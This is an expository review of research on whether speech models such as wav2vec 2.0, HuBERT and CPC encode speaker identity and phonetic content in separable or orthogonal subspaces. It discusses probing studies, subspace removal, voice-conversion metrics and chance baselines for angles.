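# Speaker and Content in Speech Models: Do Neural Features Separate Cleanly?

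## Voices, words and the models that represent them

A speech model is a neural network that turns recorded speech into lists of numbers, which other programs use to transcribe the speech, recognise the speaker or produce new speech. A recording carries two kinds of information that listeners easily tell apart. The content is the sequence of speech sounds and words, and the speaker identity is whatever distinguishes one person from another, including voice quality, pitch, timing, accent and even word choice. A general-purpose model needs both. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *WavLM* that speaker verification depends on the voice regardless of the words, while the reverse is true of speech recognition.

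People easily tell a speaker's voice apart from the words spoken. Does a network that carries both also represent them separately? The answer matters beyond speech technology because the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that language models represent concepts as directions, depends on a similar assumption that representations have separable parts.

### How the voice produces speech

Phoneticians explain speech with source-filter theory, which *Formant analysis of vertebrate vocalizations* (Fitch, Anikin and colleagues, 2025) reviews for humans and other animals. The source is the vibration of the vocal folds in the larynx, driven by air from the lungs. Listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. The vibration also produces energy at whole multiples of that rate, so folds vibrating 100 times a second produce harmonics at 200, 300 and 400 Hz and upwards. The sound then travels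 through the throat, mouth and nose, together called the vocal tract, which acts as a filter. Air in the tract resonates at certain frequencies, called formants, and the tract lets through energy near the formants and suppresses the energy between them. Moving the tongue, lips and jaw shifts the formants, and the lowest of them determine the vowel. For example, the first two formants are far apart in "beet" and close together in "bought".

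Source and filter vary largely independently in speech, which makes it tempting to assign the voice to the source and the words to the filter. The physics does not allow it, because the filter also depends on the size of the speaker. For a uniform tube, closed at the vocal folds and open at the lips, the formants fall at

F_i = (2i − 1) · c / 4L

where c is the speed of sound in warm, humid air (about 350 metres per second) and L is the length of the tract. Lammert and Narayanan (2015), in *On Short-Time Estimation of Vocal Tract Length from Formant Frequencies*, worked with five speakers whose tracts ranged from 14.5 to 18.0 cm. The formula puts the first formant of a neutral vowel near 603 Hz for the shortest of these tracts and near 486 Hz for the longest. A movement of the tongue shifts the same formant. One measured frequency therefore reflects both the phone (a single speech sound)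 and the person.

Luthra (2023), in *Why are listeners hindered by talker variability?*, notes that vowels overlap so much across talkers that one talker's vowel in "heed" can have the same first and second formants as another's in "hid". According to *Speaker and Accent Variation Are Handled Differently*, a study of native and non-native listeners, the first formant of women's "seat" is closer to that of men's "sit" than to that of men's "seat". People still identify vowels almost perfectly, partly because they use what they know of the voice to interpret the sound, though they respond more slowly when the talker keeps changing. Luthra describes a corpus analysis in which rescaling each speaker's formants left considerable differences between speakers, and facts such as the speaker's gender still helped to identify the vowel. He adds that adjusting for a talker does not require discarding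 information about the talker.

### Representations, directions and probes

A speech model divides a recording into short steps called frames, usually 10 or 20 milliseconds long. It represents each frame as a list of numbers, called a vector. The model computes these vectors in stages, called layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a frame has a different representation at every layer. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry.

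Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, each say "ee" and "s", and a toy model gives each sound a pair of numbers. The table shows two ways the model might arrange them.

| Frame | Square layout | Slanted layout |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, "ee" | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Ana, "s" | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Ben, "ee" | (4, 3) | (6, 3) |
| Ben, "s" | (1, 3) | (3, 3) |

In the square layout, the phones differ only in the first number and the speakers only in the second. A direction is a way of moving through this space, such as horizontally from "s" to "ee" or vertically from Ana to Ben. A subspace consists of a set of directions and everything that can be reached by combining them. One direction is enough to describe the difference between two speakers, but describing the differences among forty may take many.

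A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the vectors, without changing the model, to test whether an attribute can be read from them. A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. In the square layout, a linear probe can identify Ben every time by checking whether the second number is above 2.

Researchers can also remove a direction from a frame's vector z. If v is a vector of length one in that direction, then z′ = z − (z · v)v is z without its component along v. Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, call this collapsing the subspace. Collapsing the vertical direction turns both Ben's "ee", which was at (4, 3), and Ana's "ee" into (4, 0), which removes the speaker information but keeps the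 phone information.

### Models trained on unlabelled speech

Most of the evidence comes from self-supervised speech models, which learn from audio without transcripts or speaker names. They are trained to predict hidden parts of a recording.

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020) introduced wav2vec 2.0, a model whose first stage converts the waveform into one vector every 20 milliseconds. Training masks about half of these time steps. For each masked step, the network must pick the correct sound unit from a set that also contains 100 wrong ones, taken from other masked steps of the same utterance. Since all the candidates normally come from the same voice, recognising the voice does not help the network choose between them.

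HuBERT replaces the multiple choice with labels. Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted frames into 100 clusters by their acoustic features and trained the network to predict the cluster of each masked frame. They then clustered the trained network's internal vectors into 500 groups and trained again on those labels. The base version has 12 main layers with 768 numbers per frame. WavLM keeps HuBERT's task but mixes noise or a second talker into some recordings, while the labels still come from the original speech. Chen and colleagues intended this to make the network identify the main speaker as well as the content.

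None of these objectives contains a term that rewards separating voice from words. Hsu and colleagues nevertheless open their paper by saying that a high-fidelity speech representation includes disentangled aspects of the content and of its delivery, including speaker identity. Liu and colleagues give a reason to expect separation even without such a term. They argue that because speaker and phone vary independently in the processes that generate speech, a representation that predicts speech efficiently should separate them.

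These models date from 2020 and 2021. The field has since moved on to systems that join a speech encoder to a large language model, as Pasad (2025) describes in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, but studies of internal structure published in 2025 and 2026 still use HuBERT and WavLM.

### Measuring a change of voice

Voice conversion re-synthesises an utterance so that it keeps its words but sounds like another person. People use it in entertainment, in language teaching and to hide a speaker's identity. In one common method, a speech model turns the recording into vectors called frames, a conversion step alters them, and a network called a vocoder generates new audio from the result. Conversion can also test whether speaker and content separate in the model's features, and one stated aim of *SSL-GMMVC* (2026), a conversion method, is to study the representation space.

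To check that conversion preserved the words, researchers run a speech recogniser on the output and compute the word error rate (WER), which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. One wrong word and one missing word in a ten-word sentence give a WER of 20%. The recogniser also makes mistakes on unaltered recordings, so researchers need to report the WER for those alongside the WER for the converted ones.

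The usual measure for the voice is the equal error rate (EER). A speaker-verification system scores how alike two recordings are and accepts them as the same person if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold increases the rate of false rejections and lowers the rate of false acceptances. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where these two rates are equal, and 50% is chance. A good verifier has an EER close to zero on ordinary recordings. Chen and colleagues reported between 0.383% and 0.986% on three standard test lists.

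The equal error rate (EER) has two different uses on altered speech. *LinearVC* (Kamper, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a verifier can tell converted speech from real speech of the target speaker, so an EER near 50% means that it cannot. Privacy research compares the altered speech with the source speaker instead. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) defines an attacker who has other recordings of the speaker and tries to match them to the disguised utterance, so an EER near 50% means that the attacker cannot tell who was talking. A high EER is good in both cases, but neither result implies the other. A system that gave everyone the same synthetic voice might hide the source very well without resembling any target, while a skilled imitation of the target might keep the source speaker's rhythm, which an attacker could recognize.

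The privacy figure also depends on how good the attacker is. Tomashenko and colleagues let their attacker run the same anonymisation system and retrain the verifier on its output, and they warn that a badly trained verifier gives a false sense of privacy. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) supports this warning, reporting that the best attackers in a follow-up contest cut the EER by 25–44% relative to the baseline attacker. The 2026 edition of the challenge uses a stronger attacker again, so its figures are not directly comparable with those of 2024 (*LiveAnon*, 2026). An EER of this kind is therefore best read as an upper estimate of how well the speaker is hidden.

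### Five meanings of "separate"

"Separation" of speaker and content often means different things in different papers. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, observe that studies have made different assumptions, often unstated, about what it takes for a subspace to represent a concept. At least five different claims of separation appear in the literature.

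In the weakest form of separation, both attributes are readable, meaning that one probe can predict the speaker and another the phone from the same vectors. This holds in both layouts of the table. In the slanted one, "the second number is above 2" still identifies Ben, and "the first number minus the second is above 1.5" identifies "ee".

A claim about orthogonality is stronger, because it requires the directions that distinguish speakers to be at right angles to those that distinguish phones. The slanted layout does not meet this requirement because its speaker direction is at 45 degrees to the phone direction, even though both attributes are perfectly readable. Collapsing the speaker direction removes the speaker but also reduces the distance between the two phones from 3 to about 2.1, and with real, noisy frames a phone classifier would make more mistakes.

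Two attributes are independently changeable if someone can change one without changing the other. Voice conversion tests this directly. The attributes don't have to be orthogonal. In the slanted layout, for example, adding (2, 2) to any of Ana's frames gives exactly Ben's frame for the same phone.

Containment and removal are harder to satisfy. Naowarat and colleagues define four measures for a speaker subspace. Retention is how accurately a probe predicts the speaker from inside the subspace, and leakage is how accurately it does so from outside. Purity is the error of a phone probe inside the subspace, and interference is the error of a phone probe after the subspace is removed. The speaker is contained when retention is high and leakage is low, and the subspace is disentangled from phones when purity is high and interference is low. If the square layout had a third number that copied the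 second, the second would still reveal the speaker and still be orthogonal to the phone direction, but deleting it would not remove the speaker information, because the copy would remain.

Changing Ana's voice to Ben's can succeed even when the content part of the representation still holds traces of Ana, because the synthesiser may take the voice only from the part meant for it. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) documents a similar case in an audio codec (a network that compresses sound) built to separate speech from room acoustics. Probes found leakage that swapping the parts and listening to the result did not expose.

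Statistical independence, the most demanding of the five, means that no method can recover any information about the speaker from the content part. Removal in the usual, linear sense can succeed without it. Suppose one speaker's frames scatter widely around a point and another's cluster tightly around the same point. Their averages are the same, so a standard linear probe does no better than chance, but a classifier that measures distance from the centre can tell the speakers apart. Independence can also fail because of what people say. If nine in ten of Ana's frames are "ee" and nine in ten of Ben's are "s", the square layout stays orthogonal, yet guessing the speaker from the first number alone is correct 90% of the time. Naowarat and colleagues point out more generally that no subspace can be well disentangled if the concepts themselves are entangled.

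The slanted layout also shows a gap in Liu and colleagues' argument for expecting orthogonal subspaces. In that layout, Ana and Ben say each phone equally often, so the speaker and phone labels are independent, but the speaker and phone directions still meet at 45 degrees. Independent labels make orthogonality plausible but do not guarantee it, so it has to be measured.

### Why speech is a good test case

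Speaker and phone are an unusually easy pair of concepts to study. Most of this research uses LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobook readings that identifies the reader of every recording. Software can align the transcripts with the audio to give each frame a phone label. Liu and colleagues used this method on a small portion of LibriSpeech to label 39 phone categories for 40 speakers, with about eight minutes of speech per person. Since everyone who speaks at length uses nearly all the phones, the data include almost every combination of speaker and phone. Text data are rarely so balanced. For example, gender and profession, which Naowarat and colleagues examine in the text model BERT, are correlated in written biographies themselves.

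The physical causes are also understood, so a researcher knows how a change of speaker should alter the sound. For example, a vocal tract 10% longer lowers the formants by about 10%. A vocoder makes the result of an intervention audible, so anyone can listen and judge whether the voice changed and the words stayed the same.

LibriSpeech readers are volunteers who recorded themselves, presumably each in their own room with their own microphone, so a probe that predicts the speaker labels may partly be detecting the recording setup.

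## What classifiers can read from speech models

An attribute is decodable from a model's representations if a probe trained on some of the vectors predicts it better than chance on others. Decodability is the weakest of the five claims of separation and the easiest to test. Speaker and phone are both decodable from almost every model discussed here, but the scores depend on the probe and the data as well as the model.

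### Probes and their controls

A linear probe can only divide the space with flat boundaries. A non-linear probe usually has a hidden layer, a set of units that each compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers and output zero if the sum is negative. A final step combines these outputs, which allows the boundaries to bend. If a linear probe succeeds, a weighted sum is enough to recover the attribute. A non-linear probe can succeed even when a weighted sum is not enough, so its success shows only that the information is there in some form. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* (2026) recommends running both kinds, because a linear probe alone can miss some of the information in a vector.

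For phones, adding a hidden layer to the classifier seems to matter little. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) probed HuBERT for 38 phone classes with and without one in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*. They measured performance by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and weights rare and common phones equally. Over the top three layers of the fully trained model, it averaged 0.74 with the hidden layer in the classifier and 0.72 without.

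Researchers also need to know how well a probe could do without information from the model. The majority-class baseline is the score for always giving the most common label. A control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019, trains the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does well on those too, its success on the real labels is weak evidence about the model. Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) ran a simple version in *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* by shuffling the labels. Their linear phone probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.646 on the true labels and about 0.015 on the shuffled ones, with a majority-class baseline of 0.003.

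Rahul and colleagues tested their phone probe on people who were not in its training data, but a speaker-identity probe can't be tested this way because it has to learn a label for each person. Speaker accuracy therefore always refers to a closed list of known people.

### Speaker attributes in eleven models

Chiu, Fung and colleagues conducted the broadest survey of speaker information in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (2025, revised 2026). They examined 11 models from four families, including wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, using recordings from TextrolSpeech, which contains more than 330 hours of English from 1,327 speakers. For every layer, they averaged the frames of each utterance into one vector and trained a probe with a single hidden layer of 500 units on 212,400 of these vectors.

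The probe's tasks were to identify the speaker, gender and emotion (out of eight), and to classify pitch, tempo and energy as high, normal or low. The table gives the range of peak layers and peak test accuracies. Layer 0 is the output of the model's first stage, before the 12 main layers of a base model or the 24 to 48 of a larger one.

| Attribute | Peak layer, six base models | Accuracy | Peak layer, five larger models | Accuracy |
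|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | 0–9 | 76–87% | 3–7 | 95–100% |
| Gender | 3–7 | 99–100% | 2–18 | 99.5–100% |
| Pitch | 0–1 | 94–95% | 0–1 | 93.5–96% |
| Tempo | 9–11 | 84.5–87.5% | 15–48 | 86–89.5% |
| Energy | 1–11 | 68.5–75% | 2–12 | 71–77% |
| Emotion | 5–11 | 89–91% | 9–18 | 93.5–95.5% |

A random guess among 1,327 people would be right less than once in a thousand tries, so classifiers can clearly identify the speaker from all 11 models. The test set had only 200 utterances, so a score of 84% has a margin of error of about five points either way. On the validation set of 23,603 utterances, the base models score 72–84% and the larger ones 95–99%, so the gap between the two groups is real, though the rankings within each group may be due to chance.

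Size probably explains more of that gap than training data does. Two of the base models come in a "Plus" version, which has the same architecture but much more pre-training speech. On the validation set, WavLM's Plus version scored about two points higher than the ordinary one, but UniSpeech-SAT's scored more than three points lower.

The emotion scores are less impressive than they look because about 84% of the collection comes from two sources in which every recording is labeled "Neutral". A probe that always predicted "Neutral" would score around 84%.

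Chiu and colleagues suggest that the models recognise people by their combination of gender, pitch and energy, because probe accuracy for all of these peaks in the early-to-middle layers. Matching peaks are weak evidence for this, since several attributes can be readable at the same depth without the model using one to compute another. The study also averages features over each utterance, blurring the phones together and leaving what stays constant, which favours information about the speaker. The probe has a hidden layer, so its accuracy does not show that speakers are linearly separable.

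### Does depth remove the voice?

Chiu and colleagues found that the accuracy of speaker classifiers fell from the middle layers onwards in most speech models, but rose again in the final layers of some of the larger ones. This late rise doesn't fit the usual account, in which the lower layers hold acoustic detail and the upper layers retain the words but lose information about the voice.

A similar recovery appears in a base model under stricter conditions. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, trained linear probes on single frames of LibriSpeech from the base version of wav2vec 2.0. Their accuracies at five depths were:

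| Layer | Speaker | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.7% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 73.3% | 65.8% |
| 6 | 49.3% | 75.6% |
| 9 | 67.3% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 95.3% | 58.7% |

At the top layer, the probe identifies the speaker from a single frame 95% of the time, against a majority baseline of about 0.4%. A linear classifier using 25 standard acoustic measurements of such frames, including pitch and formants, reaches 6%. Much of the difference probably comes from the surrounding speech, which can influence the upper layers but not measurements of a single frame.

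Pasad offers a likely reason for the late rise in speaker information. She compared every layer with the features that enter the first main layer and found that wav2vec 2.0 becomes less similar to them in its middle layers and more similar again at the end. Its training target comes from those early features. Since the task itself does not reward knowing the voice, the late speaker information may be a by-product of reproducing them. In HuBERT and WavLM, whose targets come from deeper in a network, the similarity recovers less at the end.

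Sadok and Alameda-Pineda (2026), in *InsideSSL*, also used linear probes on LibriSpeech and reported that speaker accuracy falls in the deeper layers. They found that wav2vec 2.0's vectors collapse into a few dimensions near the end of the network, which may make the score there unusually sensitive to how the probe is trained. Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, probed four versions of wav2vec 2.0, pre-trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese. Speaker accuracy peaked around layers 2 to 4, dipped in layers 5 to 9, and only sometimes rose again in the final layer. In the last two layers of the French model, it was lower than in a network with random weights. Speaker accuracy therefore recovers in the late layers of some models, but depth alone does not predict whether it will.

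### Where phones and words become readable

Pasad measured phone and word content with canonical correlation analysis, which finds weighted sums of the vectors that correlate with weighted sums of the labels. For each phone, she averaged the middle third of the frames to reduce the influence of neighbouring sounds. For each word, she averaged all the frames. In wav2vec 2.0, both kinds of content peak in the intermediate layers and drop sharply at the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, phone content is highest in the final layers. Frames near the centre of a word contain the most information about which word it is.

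The exact layer where phones are easiest to read depends on the measure. Tanibata and colleagues probed single frames and found that layer 9 of 12 was best in HuBERT. They also tracked the model through training and found that the phone score rose from 0.18 after 100 steps to 0.76 at the end, while pitch in hertz was easy to read almost from the start and always easiest in layer 1.

In their results, pitch in hertz, which depends heavily on who is talking, is harder to read from the middle layers than from the early ones. Whether a frame is high or low for that particular speaker is slightly easier to read from the middle layers than from the others. The network may therefore partly adjust for the speaker's voice, as human listeners do, although the differences between layers for relative pitch are small.

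In wav2vec 2.0, classifiers identify phones best from roughly the same layers where they identify speakers worst. Even at layer 6, though, Shen and colleagues' probe identified the correct speaker in half of the frames. The balance between speaker and content information changes with depth, but the two are not separated into different layers.

### Speech recognisers and language models

Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, learned from transcribed speech, so its training rewards getting the words right. Pasad found that word content in its encoder, the part that processes the audio, increases up to the last layer. The encoder also contains information about how the words are spoken. According to *Beyond Transcription* (2025), a probe on layer 22 of Whisper-large-v3 identified accents with 97.0% accuracy.

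In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) used recordings of the same sentences in seven speaking styles, such as whispered, laughing and sad. They trained a linear probe to identify the style using all the speakers but one, then tested it on the one left out. In Whisper-large-v2, accuracy rose from about 51% at the first layer to 83% at the last, compared with 14.3% by chance. The result shows that training a model to transcribe does not necessarily remove information about how people speak, though it concerns style rather than speaker identity.

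Most speech language models place an encoder like Whisper's in front of a language model, which makes it hard to tell which part is responsible for a result. Rahul and colleagues avoided this problem by probing Gemma-4-12B, a Google model that feeds 40-millisecond slices of raw audio almost directly into its 48 language-model layers. Linear probes on averaged utterances identified the speaker with 99.7% accuracy at layer 6. Accuracy fell to 1.6% by layer 24 and 0.4% at the last layer, against a chance level of 0.2%. Accuracy for phones peaked later, at layer 11, and then also fell.

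Gender, however, remained almost perfectly readable to the end. The final 0.4% accuracy in identifying speakers is about twice chance, which is roughly what knowing only their gender would give. Gemma-4-12B has far more parameters than the models in Chiu and colleagues' survey but shows no late recovery of speaker information, so size alone does not produce one. The decline may overstate the loss, because the data contain only about ten recordings per person and a non-linear probe might find speaker information that these linear ones missed.

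### What speaker embeddings reveal besides the speaker

The reverse test starts from a speaker embedding, a single vector computed for a whole recording by a network trained to tell people apart. This training does not require the vector to hold the words or the mood of the recording.

Chiu and colleagues applied their probe to five such networks. Accuracy was 98–99% for the speaker, 67.5–71.5% for the three levels of tempo and 84.5–93% for emotion. The general-purpose models did better on tempo, at 84.5% or more. The emotion figures need the same caution as before. Here the speaker's identity also helps the probe, because everyone in the two neutral sources has only the neutral label. Emotion accuracy on the validation set was 90–94%. Even if the probe made no mistakes on the neutral sources, it must have classified roughly a third to two thirds of the emotional recordings correctly, which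 suggests that the networks retain some information about emotion.

As early as 2019, Raj, Snyder and colleagues found, in *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors*, that x-vectors, then a standard speaker embedding, captured spoken content and properties of the recording channel. Wang, Qian and Yu (2025), in *What Does the Speaker Embedding Encode?*, describe experiments on still older methods, including the d-vector, which averages the frame vectors of a network trained only to classify speakers. In nearly 95% of cases, a probe with one hidden layer could tell from these vectors which of 30 fixed sentences a person had read. The vectors did not reliably reveal individual words and revealed nothing about word order. Averaging presumably preserves the overall mix of sounds, which is enough to tell 30 known sentences apart but not nearly enough to produce a transcript.

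*Residual Information in Deep Speaker Embedding Architectures* (Stan, 2023) compared six newer networks on recordings of 46 people reading the same prompts. A regression model predicted each prompt's number from the embedding with a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.80, which Stan takes as a sign of residual content. But if people read the prompts in order, the number also reflects the recording session, and she found that each speaker's embeddings cluster by session. Her probes also distinguished studio from home recordings with F1 scores of 0.87 to 0.95, but no speaker recorded in both settings, so speaker identity alone could explain the result. The clusters within a single speaker are better evidence that the embeddings encode recording conditions.

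The content that leaks seems to be the sound of the words more than their meaning. *Probing Deep Speaker Embeddings for Speaker-related Tasks* (2022) reports that speaker embeddings are surprisingly sensitive to the words spoken but contain little semantic information. *Speech Codec Probing from Semantic and Phonetic Perspectives* (2026) finds that audio codecs also capture more phonetic than semantic information.

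### What a high score leaves open

A probe's accuracy does not measure how much of a representation an attribute takes up. Instead of probing the vectors, Shen and colleagues predicted them from known features, such as the speaker, the phone and acoustic measurements. They left out one type of feature at a time to see how much worse the prediction became. In wav2vec 2.0, leaving out the speaker worsened the prediction less than leaving out phonetic or acoustic features, even though speakers were easier to decode than phones at the top layer. After fine-tuning for speech recognition, the speaker was still decodable from the top layers but contributed very little to them. The comparison is rough because a feature described by more numbers tends to explain more.

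A classifier's ability to read information from a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Koduru and colleagues read the speaking style with 78–80% accuracy from every language-model layer of Qwen2-Audio, a speech language model. When they asked the model to describe the tone, it was right only 19.7% of the time. Qwen2.5-Omni, which was also trained to generate speech, was right 53.7% of the time. A third model, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven speaking styles, including whispering and laughing.

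A successful probe does not show how to remove the information either. In the slanted layout of Ana and Ben, the second number alone identifies Ben. Deleting it leaves 4 and 1 for Ana's "ee" and "s", and 6 and 3 for Ben's. A new linear probe can still get three of the four frames right, and a non-linear probe, which can combine several thresholds, can get all four.

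## Are the speaker and phone subspaces orthogonal?

The angle between the speaker and phone directions is easy to see in a toy model with two numbers per frame. In a trained model, researchers don't know the directions in advance, so they have to estimate them from labelled speech before measuring the angle.

Liu and colleagues did this in 2023 with two kinds of model older than HuBERT. Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), from 2018, trains a network to pick the true upcoming frames from among wrong ones. Autoregressive predictive coding (APC), from 2019, trains a network to predict a later frame directly. The main results are for CPC-big, which produces 512 numbers every 10 milliseconds and learned from 6,000 hours of English. The wrong frames in its training came from the same speaker as the true ones, as is normal in wav2vec 2.0.

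### From averages to angles

Liu and colleagues first averaged all the frames of each of the 40 LibriSpeech readers described earlier, which blurs the phones together. They also averaged all the frames of each of the 39 phones, which blurs the voices together. Lastly, they averaged the frames for each combination of reader and phone, which gave 1,560 more averages.

They then applied principal component analysis (PCA) to each set. PCA finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. This produced ranked lists of speaker directions from the 40 reader averages and phone directions from the 39 phone averages. PCA on the raw frames gave no such clear pattern, which Liu and colleagues attributed to noise.

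In the last step, Liu and colleagues compared each of the top 20 speaker directions in CPC-big with the closest phone direction. Each direction is a vector of length one, so the absolute value of the dot product of two directions is the absolute cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they lie on the same line. The absolute cosine averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26. These values correspond to angles of about 83 and 75 degrees.

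Of the top 13 directions in the combined averages, ten line up only with phone directions and one only with a speaker direction. The strongest direction runs from fricatives such as "s" to vowels and hardly differs between readers. Phones therefore account for far more of the variation than speakers do, although the numbers of phones and speakers are almost equal.

The remaining two directions mix both attributes, separating men from women and also separating some phones. This does not necessarily count against orthogonality. PCA ranks directions by variance, so when a speaker direction and a phone direction have nearly equal variance, it can return two blends of them instead. If the square layout were as tall as it is wide, PCA could return the two diagonals just as well as the horizontal and vertical. Liu and colleagues report a cosine of only 0.169 between a leading speaker direction and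 a leading phone direction.

### How close to a right angle is chance?

Liu and colleagues did not compare their 0.13 with a chance level, and random directions are nearly orthogonal when there are many dimensions. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) showed in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that the cosine between two random directions in p dimensions is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√p, which is 0.044 for 512 dimensions.

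If the directions were random, the largest absolute cosine between one speaker direction and the 39 phone directions would typically be about 0.11, or 2.4 standard deviations. The largest across all 780 pairs of 20 speaker and 39 phone directions would be about 0.15. The corresponding measured values, 0.13 and 0.26, are both higher, so by this calculation the two sets of directions are slightly less orthogonal than random ones would be.

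The calculation assumes, however, that the frames spread evenly over all 512 dimensions, and in speech models they don't. Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, measured the spread in CPC-big and five other models with IsoScore, which is roughly the proportion of dimensions in even use. It ranged from near 0 to 0.18 across models and layers. Even the highest value would leave CPC-big with about 92 effective dimensions, and random directions confined to fewer dimensions overlap more:

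| Effective dimensions | Standard deviation of a random cosine | Largest of 39, typically |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 92 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

The average of 0.13 is below the chance level of at least 0.25, so the speaker directions are more nearly orthogonal to the phone directions than random directions in the same space would be.

Other findings on how these models use their dimensions conflict less than they seem to. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) describes wav2vec 2.0's vectors as strongly anisotropic, meaning that they favour some directions over others. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda conclude that most speech models make rich use of the space, because the entropy of the variance across dimensions stays between about 0.75 and 0.82 of its maximum. But entropy is logarithmic, so in an eight-second recording of 400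 frames, 0.75 of the maximum corresponds to 400 to the power 0.75, or about 90 evenly used dimensions, and 0.82 corresponds to about 135. Both are well short of the base models' 768 dimensions.

Counting effective dimensions is still a rough correction, because real variance falls off gradually. Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) used a better correction in *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*. They recorded about 100 neurons in each of two monkeys and asked whether the activity before a reach occupied different dimensions from the activity during it. For a baseline, they drew random sets of dimensions, weighted by the variance of the recorded data. The preparatory and movement dimensions overlapped less than the random sets did, so chance alone did not explain their near-orthogonality. The same procedure would suit Liu and colleagues' 512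 dimensions.

The problem grows with the size of the model. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) gives an average angle of 88.7 degrees between small random subspaces in a language model with about 4,000 dimensions, so an angle close to 90 degrees should be expected there by chance.

### Removing the speaker directions

Orthogonality can also be tested without knowing what angles to expect by chance. If the speaker directions are at right angles to the phone directions, collapsing the speaker directions should remove information about the speaker and leave the phones as easy to identify as before.

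Liu and colleagues tested the result with linear probes on single frames and with a discrimination task that needs no training. Each trial of the task uses three short stretches of speech, for example two instances of "aba" and one of "apa". An error occurs when the model's vector for one "aba" is closer to the vector for "apa" than to the vector for the other "aba". In the harder version, the two instances of "aba" come from different people.

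They first collapsed all 40 speaker directions for the readers whose averages had defined those directions. For comparison, they also subtracted each reader's average from that reader's frames. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Model | Test | Original | Average subtracted | Directions collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPC-big | Speaker probe | 0.45 | 76.07 | 82.30 |
| | Phone probe | 25.18 | 25.19 | 25.37 |
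| | Discrimination across speakers | 4.11 | 3.97 | 3.77 |
| CPC-small | Speaker probe | 10.21 | 67.08 | 84.69 |
| | Phone probe | 36.47 | 36.11 | 37.20 |
| | Discrimination across speakers | 8.10 | 7.38 | 6.73 |
| APC | Speaker probe | 15.47 | 83.02 | 85.47 |
| | Phone probe | 36.29 | 36.15 | 36.75 |
| | Discrimination across speakers | 9.83 | 9.09 | 9.24 |

In CPC-big, the speaker probe's error rate rises from almost zero to 82.3%, while the phone probe's hardly changes. Phone discrimination improves in all three models. It also improves when all the speech comes from one person, with the error rate in CPC-big falling from 3.38% to 3.24%. The phone probe doesn't improve in the same way, presumably because it already learns during training to ignore unhelpful directions, whereas the discrimination task uses plain distances, and every speaker difference adds to those.

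Comparing collapsing with subtraction helps answer the question of angles, because subtraction works equally well at any angle. Subtracting each reader's average moves all readers' frames to a common centre. In the slanted layout, this would leave "ee" and "s" as far apart as before, whereas collapsing the speaker direction brings them closer together. If a real model had an overlap that large, the phone probe should therefore do clearly worse after collapsing than after subtraction. The difference is 0.18 percentage points in CPC-big, 0.6 in APC and 1.1 in CPC-small.

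Even this is weaker evidence for orthogonality than it seems, because a model may encode phone information in more dimensions than a probe needs. In HuBERT, Naowarat and colleagues removed speaker subspaces of up to 500 of the 768 dimensions with little harm to a phone probe's performance. So removing 40 of 512 directions might do little damage even if some of them overlapped with the phone subspace.

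Speaker information is harder to remove when the speaker directions are estimated from different people. Liu and colleagues estimated the directions again from 251 other LibriSpeech readers and applied them to the original 40. They chose how many directions to collapse based on the effect on phone discrimination, which gave 57 for CPC-big. The speaker probe's error then reached only 65.5%, so the probe still identified the correct speaker out of 40 for about 34% of frames, compared with 2.5% by chance. The errors for CPC-small and APC were similar, at 65.1% and 69.5%. Subtracting each utterance's average, which doesn't require speaker directions, removed slightly more speaker information in every model.

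Phone discrimination across speakers still improved. On another 40 readers, whose speech was not used to choose the number of directions, the error fell from 4.22% to 4.01% in CPC-big and from 7.48% to 6.37% in CPC-small. It also fell in APC, but subtraction lowered it more.

Collapsing more directions does not solve the problem. Beyond about 50 directions in CPC-big, speaker error rose only slowly and phone discrimination began to worsen. Liu and colleagues suspect that the lower-ranked directions describe peculiarities of the 251 readers. The speaker subspace they found is close to orthogonal to the phone subspace, but much of what identifies a new speaker lies outside it. The angle between the two subspaces does not measure that part.

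### One number for two subspaces

A list of cosines can also hide a large total overlap, because small overlaps add up. Suppose a speaker direction had a cosine of 0.13 with each of the 39 phone directions. The squared cosines would sum to 39 × 0.0169, or about 0.66, so about two thirds of the speaker direction's squared length would lie inside the phone subspace, even though it is nearly orthogonal to each phone direction. The list also gives a direction with hardly any variance the same weight as the most important one.

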